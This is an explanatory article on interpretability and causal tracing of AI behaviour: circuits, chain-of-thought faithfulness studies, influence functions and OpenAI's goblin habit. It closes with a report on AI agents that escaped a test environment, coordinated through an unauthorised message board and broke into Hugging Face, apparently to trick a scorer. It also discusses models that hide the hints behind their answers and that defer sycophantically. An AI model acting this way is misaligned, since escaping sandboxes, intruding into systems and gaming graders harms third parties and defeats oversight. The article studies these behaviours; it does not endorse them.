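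Self-repair matters for fixing faults as well as explaining them. If an engineer removes the component that produced a harmful output, the repair may fail because a backup that played no part in the original output can produce the same one next time.

### Circuits and causal abstraction

Single components rarely do a whole task. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections within a network that does the task. A standard example is the circuit that completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". To check a proposed circuit, researchers switch off everything else and see whether the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". They may also switch off only the circuit and see whether the model fails.

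A circuit shows where a computation happens, but researchers also want to know what the circuit computes. They might propose a short algorithm and match each of its steps to particular neurons. Under the theory of *causal abstraction*, the algorithm counts as an explanation if changing one of its steps has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses a task small enough to follow by hand. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR function). One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either is true.

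Suppose a researcher suspects that the network follows the "at least one, but not both" algorithm and that a certain neuron records whether both inputs are 1. She runs the network on the inputs 1 and 1, and it correctly outputs 0. She then repeats the run but replaces the neuron's activation with its activation from a run on 1 and 0. If she is right, the network now has "at least one" set to true and "both" set to false, so it should output 1. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps for which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. A score of 100% means that the algorithm and the network are causally aligned.

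### A confirmed case in a large model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the clearest explanations of a model's internal processes that has passed a test by intervention. The study examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether it had first identified the state as Texas or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

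The researchers first trained an imitation of Claude, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They traced how these features influenced one another on the Dallas prompt and hypothesized that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Because the imitation is imperfect, they then tested the hypothesis on Claude itself.

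Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital led it to give an answer that wasn't a capital. Finally, suppressing the Texas features and activating California features, identified from a prompt about Oakland, led the model to answer "Sacramento". This last result is hard to explain unless the answer depended partly on an intermediate step that identified the state.

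The explanation is incomplete even here, because Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, a shortcut the model used alongside the two-step route. They found such parallel routes on almost every prompt they investigated.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose the prompts themselves, so the share could be quite different for, say, a random sample of customers' complaints. Some of their tests are also weaker than others, because the procedure fixes activity up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on internal features. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

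### Why several explanations can pass

An explanation that passes the test may not be the only one that can. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the evidence can narrow it to one value, and Méloux and colleagues extended the term to explanations of neural networks. They used networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation.

One of their XOR networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits in it that did the task perfectly. The circuits averaged 535.8 interpretations each, meaning ways of assigning logical steps to neurons that fitted all the activations, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 perfectly aligned matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

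They then trained many more small networks on various logical functions. Fewer than 2% had exactly one perfectly aligned match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. XOR also has only four inputs, so few cases could expose a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but not significantly further beyond four functions. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

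In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found alternative circuits that differ much more. They worked mainly with GPT-2, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalizing reuse of the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96. With the rest of the network switched off, each produced the right name every time. When they switched off either circuit and left everything else on, accuracy fell to about 46%, close to guessing.

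Each circuit therefore passes both of the usual tests, but that doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. Switching off the first leaves over 90% of the second in place, yet the model fails. The 96 shared connections may be vital, or other parts of the network may interfere with what is left of the second circuit. Chen and colleagues believe both circuits are normally active, so they distinguish them from backups. But they searched roughly 32,500 connections, and they may have assembled a circuit that works in isolation but isn't how the full model does the task.

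A circuit of three connections also chose the right name 86.7% of the time on its own. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Similarly, the lender who refuses anyone with two of three black marks would still refuse an applicant with all three if one mark were removed, but not if two were.

The search method can also affect the result. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from one popular method when they changed the order in which it checked the attention heads, and from another when they changed only the names in the sentences.

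### How much of a group is needed

Nobody can list every circuit in a large model, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. For each two-step question, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons, including the empty one.

| Model | Answers flipped by patching all 12 | Of those, answers that two non-overlapping subsets could each flip | Fewest neurons needed for the *Lion King* answer |
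|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 7 |

The statement "these 12 neurons changed the answer" is true, but fewer than 12 were needed. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each have changed the answer.

Alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, as measured by the original margin between the two answers. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. That makes sense because a small change is enough to reverse a narrow margin, and several sets of neurons may each be able to produce that change. If the pattern holds for other systems, borderline decisions will be the hardest to trace to one internal cause.

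This evidence is preliminary. It comes from a small study of small models, and Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results. The counts also understate the alternatives in one respect, because they cover only the 12 selected neurons. Even where the study found no non-overlapping subsets, another set could exist elsewhere in the model.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a circuit found for a whole task may not be the one behind a particular answer, because a model can handle different examples of the same task in different ways. The findings also depend on the size of the components studied. In the five models covered by *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components were similar from one example to the next, but they also looked much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons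 were specific to a task but varied between examples.

### When one explanation is enough

One reply is that several explanations can be correct at once because they describe the model at different levels. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They tested a measure of this on six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting its entries. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks built on different sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. "It sorts the list" could therefore be a correct description of several networks that differ in detail.

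This removes some conflicts but not all. Méloux and colleagues compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail, and many still differed on which steps the network took. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite a case in which two research teams published contradictory explanations of the same model. They suggest preferring explanations that are simple, hard to adjust after the fact, and successful on new cases. Simplicity alone won't settle which explanation to prefer. In the small networks, it never narrowed the candidates to one, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra component is a good reason to reject an explanation.

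Another reply is that one explanation is enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people change it. That's often right for an engineer who has to stop a harmful output. She doesn't need to know whether a different circuit could also have produced the output, as long as her fix works on new inputs and no backup mechanism in the model restores the fault.

One explanation can also be enough to show that a model relied on something it shouldn't have. Suppose an auditor finds where a lender's model represents an applicant's sex, replaces the activity there with activity from an applicant of the other sex, and sees a refusal become an approval. If swaps between applicants of the same sex don't have this effect, she has good evidence that the decision depended on sex, whatever else the model was doing.

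It's much harder to show that a model did *not* use an applicant's sex. The lender might point to a circuit that yields the same refusal from income and missed payments alone, but another circuit in the same model might use sex. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that if their method finds no dangerous reasoning in a safety audit, that is only slight evidence that there is none.

A single explanation is also not enough for dividing responsibility. Under Rule A, either false entry is enough for a refusal, so a circuit that uses only the missed payment reproduces the applicant's refusal, and so does a circuit that uses only her income. The payroll firm could point to the missed-payment circuit and the credit bureau to the income circuit, and each would have a working explanation that left out its own mistake. Testing the circuits on other files would show that both are incomplete, because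 each would approve someone whom the real model refuses.

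## How far a model's own explanation reveals its causes

Most language model users can't edit a model's activations, but they can read what it writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a *chain of thought*. Developers train *reasoning models* to produce long ones. A chain of thought looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, so a loan officer who uses a model to assess an applicant might assume the reasons in it caused a refusal.

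A language model's chain of thought can affect its answer, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. But the model also does a lot of computation to produce each word, none of which has to appear in the text. An explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that produced the output, whether or not it sounds plausible.

### The hint experiment

The standard test of faithfulness plants a cause and then looks for it in the text:

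1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The hint is the only deliberate difference between the two runs, so when the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint is usually a but-for cause. Occasionally the model may have switched to that answer by chance.

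One way to test a model's explanation is to add a bias to the prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 biased prompts by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority. The models followed these biases without mentioning them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

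Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 exam-style questions with and without hints, and hints made of added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason. The acknowledgment rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

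DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from 2025. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that the two studies judged acknowledgement differently.

### What counts as a mention

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much the judging matters by using three classifiers to decide whether the text in each of the same 10,276 cases acknowledged the hint. The first searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search and passed any text without a match to a panel of three language models. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, was meant to count a hint only if the text presented the answer as depending on it. The overall acknowledgment rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%, respectively.

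The gap was much wider for some hints than for others:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to search and panel | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is B | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose B in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A data tag lists B as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found B | 88.4% | 79.4% |

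A chain of thought might note the professor's opinion, work through the question and arrive at B on what look like independent grounds, without presenting the hint as the reason. This would count as an acknowledgement if the question is whether the text alerts a reader to the hint, but not if the question is whether it gives the real reason. There were 883 cases with the professor hint in which only the search and panel found an acknowledgement, and two in which only Sonnet did.

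The choice of classifier can also change which model looks most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the search and panel but seventh under Sonnet. Young compared the classifiers with one another rather than with human judgements, so it isn't clear which was most accurate. A figure such as 39% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and counting rule produced it.

Results also depend on which text the classifier reads. Reasoning models usually keep their chain of thought separate from the final answer, and a user may see only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint. The keywords appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the final answers would have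 missed about 63% of the cases where a keyword appeared.

That paper's title suggests that the models hide what they know, which is more than the results establish. The prompt included an instruction to select an answer but none to justify it, so a short answer might leave out the hint along with everything else. The keywords were also crude, since they included "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which can easily appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint.

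### Leaving out a cause and having no effect

All these experiments count cases where a model's explanation omits a cause of its answer. Showing that a chain of thought has no effect on the answer would require different evidence.

Suppose a lender's language model reads a file in which a loan officer has typed "probably a decline". The model writes at length about the applicant's low income and refuses her the loan. Without the note, it would have written a more balanced assessment and approved her. The assessment doesn't mention the note, which was a cause of the refusal. But the assessment may well be a cause too, if the note made it more negative and that led the model to refuse her.

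Conversely, a model's explanation can correctly name the cause of its output without affecting that output. The model might write that it is refusing because of the loan officer's note, and this might be true even though it would still have refused if someone had deleted that explanation before it gave its answer.

The commentary *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats Turpin's results as evidence against the simple view that a question affects the answer only through the chain of thought. Turpin's team compared similar cases in which the bias changed the answer but no chain of thought mentioned it. If the chains of thought were otherwise alike, the bias must have reached the answer by another route. But it is doubtful that they were alike enough. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, describe the models in Turpin's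 study as interpreting the evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seemed settled in advance. A selective chain of thought could itself have carried the bias to the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested the text's influence more directly, using three small models. By the usual count, at least 80% of the chains of thought behind a hinted answer failed to mention the hint. They replaced each of these with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. They also used causal mediation analysis, which splits the hint's effect into a part that passes through the text and a part that bypasses it, and found that even chains of thought that never mentioned the hint could carry some of its influence.

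They argue that many of these chains of thought are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. To test this, they generated many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, the probability that at least one of 16 mentioned the hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. With two less conspicuous hints, extra attempts made little difference. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because 16 independent attempts would reach it if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, and a user normally reads only one chain of thought.

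### When the text drives the answer

How much a model's chain of thought affects its answer seems to depend on how hard the task is for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains of thought that had led to correct answers and altered one step in each, for example by changing a 2 to a 7 or asserting that a wrong option was right. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. A wrong final answer suggested that the altered text had influenced the model.

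Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school arithmetic, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The type of alteration might have explained the difference, because the school arithmetic had altered numbers while the other tasks had false statements. Jia and Mu therefore tried false statements on the school arithmetic, and the rate was still only 6.5%. When they altered numbers in harder arithmetic, the rate was 64.5%.

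A second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed a similar pattern. A third, trained specifically for reasoning, went wrong much less often, and its error rates did not follow the order of difficulty. Some of the figures are also too high. When two people labelled a random sample by hand, the rate for the harder reasoning tasks fell from 44% to 24%, though it stayed above the rates for the other two sets.

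A model that still answers correctly after researchers alter a step in its reasoning hasn't necessarily ignored the original reasoning. The question is still in the prompt, so the model may simply solve it again, much as a backup component inside a network can take over when researchers remove the main one. A wrong answer after the change doesn't show that the original text was faithful, either. Jia and Mu tested whether the text affects the answer, which they point out is different from whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer.

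If models depend more on written reasoning when a task is hard, they should also find it harder to use a difficult hint without writing about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports strong evidence for this. METR first repeated three of Anthropic's hints and found that the models could understand them without writing anything down, so there was no strong reason to expect the hints to appear in their written reasoning.

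METR next chose maths problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue METR supplied. The clues took some work to decode. One was an exchange of emails about a brainteaser, and adding four to the brainteaser's solution gave the answer to the maths problem. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which that reasoning plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

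That figure depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. A model that worked through the clue step by step but claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream would count as faithful. When METR required the text to acknowledge the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. They also tended to ignore clues unless METR used an unnatural prompt that pushed them to use the clues, and that prompt might have made them mention the clues more often.

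Still, the chain of thought was useful for catching the behaviour. METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the chain of thought but not the clue, and asked whether the answer had come from a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that hadn't. That false-alarm rate would matter if the behaviour were rare. If one run in a hundred used a clue, only about a fifth of the flagged runs would have used one.

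*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that a chain of thought isn't sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and METR's results are compatible with that argument. A chain of thought can help a monitor notice that something is wrong even if it doesn't give a complete or honest account of why.

The causes of a loan decision are harder to detect in a model's written reasoning than the causes of its answers to METR's maths problems. If a model gives the answer to a very difficult problem without solving it, its reasoning has an obvious gap. The reasoning for a loan refusal can look complete whatever caused it, because almost any applicant's file contains something that could justify refusing. A model also probably doesn't need to write anything down to take account of two entries in a file or to react to an applicant's name. Many everyday decisions about people are like this, so their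 causes may never appear in the text.

### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can try to train models to give more faithful explanations. In Hase and Potts's method, a model answers pairs of questions that are identical except that one contains a hint. A second model, the *simulator*, reads the chain of thought for the question with the hint and predicts the first model's answer to the question without it. If the chain of thought doesn't reveal the hint's influence, the simulator tends to predict wrongly, and the first model has to rewrite its chain of thought until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then favours the chains of thought that led to correct predictions.

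This worked well for planted hints. When gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judged whether one sentence followed from another, the simulator initially detected 12% of the answers that a hint had changed. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The training also improved explanations for hints the model hadn't seen. Instructing models to explain themselves faithfully helped much less.

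In one example, a user asked whether it was a big deal that someone had eaten her husband's last doughnut, and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion but gave other grounds for agreeing. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The model was as deferential as before, but a reader could now see why it gave that answer.

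The training helped less with other kinds of influence. Hase and Potts scored the simulator on how well it distinguished influenced answers from uninfluenced ones. For Qwen3-235B, a larger model, this score rose from 34% to 72% when the hints favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% when they counted against one, such as a fake comment in the prompt marking an option as incorrect.

Hase and Potts also tried ordinary variations of a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. Prediction accuracy improved by about two percentage points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better explanations. Training on planted hints didn't carry over to these variations. This makes the training less useful to investigators, who are usually looking for a factor that nobody planted.

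Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose a more general approach. Developers would take a factor that the chain of thought presents as decisive, change it in the prompt, and penalise the model if its new answer doesn't fit its stated reasoning. The effect of this approach on faithfulness has not yet been measured. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model might satisfy such a rule with unhelpful answers, and cite evidence that training for consistency can make some models more sycophantic.

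### Testing a stated reason

A lender can apply the same check to a single decision. Suppose its language model writes that it refused the applicant because of her low income. The lender can correct the income and have the model write new reasoning and decide again, several times if the output varies. An approval would show that the income made a difference, given everything else in her file.

If the refusal stands, the stated reason may still be true, because under Rule A the missed payment alone is enough for a refusal. The lender then has to correct the missed payment too, and compare the result using the false income with the result using the true one.

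A reason can also pass the test but be incomplete. Under Rule B, the text might name only her income, although correcting the missed payment would also have got her approved.

Under Rule A, the same omission could keep her from getting the loan. She might read that her income was too low, have the payroll firm correct its record, reapply and be refused again. To rule out a factor the text omits, such as a missed payment or the applicant's name, the lender has to change that factor too and see whether the decision changes.

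## Tracing unexpected behaviour to training or to events

A lender can rerun its model on a corrected file in seconds, but repeating the training of a large language model can take months and cost millions of dollars. Investigators therefore have to rely heavily on records to learn how a model picked up a habit, or why it did something strange under conditions that no longer exist. In 2026, OpenAI used its records to trace an odd habit of its models to their training. Later that year, outside researchers used OpenAI's records to work out why its AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

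### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its answers for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that a safety researcher had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The timing suggests that the new model caused the rise, but users may also have started asking about different things. OpenAI didn't find the numbers alarming at the time.

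Goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Many came from conversations in which the user had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of mentions per response was

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

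On average, responses with the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. This is a correlation, and people who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. Sending the same questions with and without the personality would have ruled out that explanation. Still, a difference in users' interests seems unlikely to explain a 78-fold gap, and the Nerdy system prompt told the model to use language playfully. OpenAI thought the prompt explained part of the habit.

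The company suspected that training explained the rest. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a task, a scoring system gives each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. OpenAI used its programming agent, Codex, to compare training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

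This matched comparison is better evidence than the earlier correlations because it holds the task fixed, but it doesn't control for other differences between the answers. The answers with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the playfulness may have raised their scores. Deleting the goblin from an answer and scoring it again would show whether the goblin itself affected the score. The distinction may not matter much for explaining how the habit grew, since training reinforces a whole answer, including a goblin that contributed nothing to its score.

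The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI measured how often the model did so at different points in training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started much lower. Varying the prompt was an intervention, and it established that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. But the claim that the Nerdy reward caused the spread rests on the two rates rising together while other parts of training were also changing the model. The direct test would be to repeat the training without that reward. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

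OpenAI also found a way for the habit to pass from one stage of training to the next. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate a set of example answers, some of which were written by models. If a model was rewarded for mentioning goblins in one stage, its answers can therefore bring goblins into the examples used in a later one. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search showed that GPT-5.5 had examples to learn the habit from, but not how much difference they made.

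### The goblins return

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often, and the company attributes the drop to the retirement. Retiring the personality was an intervention on the deployed system, but there was no comparison group. If former Nerdy users had then seen goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds.

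The released GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. So the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. Removing the cause of a behaviour from a deployed system doesn't undo what the model has already learned from it, or stop its successor from learning the same behaviour from the same data.

OpenAI hadn't prevented this because GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model could have acquired the habit from the old reward, from reused answers, or from both, and the published figures don't show which. Some further cause that OpenAI missed could also have contributed.

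OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. This is a sensible repair but a poor test of the explanation, because filtering the data should reduce mentions of goblins whatever caused them. Changing only the reward would have been more informative.

OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins. It also published a command that removes the instruction, so users can compare Codex's answers with and without it. But they can't repeat the comparisons of rewards, which depend on records that only OpenAI has.

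### From an output back to its training examples

OpenAI could search its data because it had a word to search for. A lender that wants to know which past borrowers' records led its model to refuse an applicant has no such term. *Training-data attribution* is meant to help by scoring how much each training example contributed to one output.

The usual definition of that contribution is the *leave-one-out effect*. Remove one past borrower's record, train the model again, and see how its output for the applicant changes. With a million records, this would take a million extra training runs. *Influence functions* are a way to estimate the effect without any retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the score of a training example *z* for an output *z′* as

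$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*,z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*,z)$$

Here *θ\** is the trained model's parameters, and the loss *L* measures how badly the model predicts an example. Each gradient ∇*L* shows how that loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The Hessian *H* describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the current parameters, which determines how far they would shift if *z* were removed from training. Dividing the score by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on *z′* would have increased without *z*. A high score means that *z* helped the model produce that output.

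A model with one parameter is enough to check the formula by hand. Suppose a lender's model predicts the same number of late payments for everyone, and training sets that number to the average of 100 past borrowers, which is 5. Let the loss be half the squared error, so that *H* is 1. One past borrower had 9 late payments, and the lender wants to know how that record affects the prediction for someone who had 8. The gradients are 5 − 9 = −4 and 5 − 8 = −3. Their product divided by 100 is 0.12, the estimated increase in the loss for the person who had 8 if the record is removed. Actually removing it lowers the average to about 4.96 and raises that loss by 0.122, very close to the estimate.

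The formula gives a close estimate when the loss is shaped like a bowl and training has reached the bottom. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that neural networks usually meet neither condition. Their loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. The standard corrections make the formula usable but change what it estimates. The Hessian is also far too large to use directly. For a model with 100 million parameters, it would have 10 quadrillion entries, so researchers approximate it.

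Even a perfect leave-one-out calculation could miss what an investigator is looking for. The effect of one record may be lost in the random variation between training runs. And if thousands of examples contain goblins, removing any one will change almost nothing, even though together they may have produced the habit. The loan applicant's two false entries pose the same problem under Rule A. The definition also fits reinforcement learning poorly, because the model generates the answers it is trained on, and removing an early one could change all the later ones.

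### How well influence functions work

To test three influence-function methods, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on a large collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores contained the pattern. They did the same for facts that link two names, such as Paris and France.

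| What the model had learned | Top-ten sentences with the pattern or fact (best method) |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
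| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

An ordinary keyword search did better on the "himself" sentences, where every result contained the pattern. It matched the best influence method on the "which" questions and did worse on the rest.

Some of the other sentences may still have been relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". With one method on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for a fact contained only one of the fact's two names, while 19% contained both. Some of the sentences with one name may have been real causes, because for less common names the researchers had removed those sentences too. But anyone trying to find where the model learned that Paris is the capital of France would mostly have got sentences that didn't connect the two.

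The percentages also depend on having a matched pair of sentences, because they come from ranking training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. Someone investigating a real output may not have a matched alternative to compare it with, and for the "anymore" and "himself" patterns, the output alone wasn't enough.

These models were small, and the researchers trained each one only once, on at most 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Studies of larger models have had mixed results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Laura Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another 2025 study, Tyler Chang and colleagues found that keyword search was better than their own influence method at retrieving text that stated a fact.

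*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) introduces a method that adjusts the model in two opposite directions and compares the two versions' loss on training examples. Its developers report strong agreement with models they retrained from scratch. Retraining is the right kind of check, though they were testing their own method.

If companies used these scores to decide who gets paid or blamed for a model's behaviour, errors could cause the "unfair compensation" and "unwarranted blame" that Sindlinger and colleagues warn of. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also cautions that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods had given negative results. A developer could do this more easily than its critics, who usually have neither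 the parameters nor the training data needed to run the other methods.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks using software tools, on a set of cybersecurity exercises called ExploitGym. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident, and researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis.

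Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report the outside analysis in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and chains of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment, but they disclose that they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

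The first batch contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion. A sample chosen that way will overrepresent agents that took part and can't show how common participation was. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board. Some of these were also in the first batch. To check whether the collection was complete, the investigators picked 100 board messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant board activity.

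The extra data helped the investigators correct at least one basic misunderstanding. The name "PHASEONE" appeared often on the board, and they had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it referred to an agent, usually one that had been organising much of the other agents' work.

They concluded from these records that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated through the board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. An internal OpenAI research model called HPIM ran roughly 95% of the agents involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, ran most or all of the others.

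### What the agents were trying to do

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI at first reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents' main aim was instead to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

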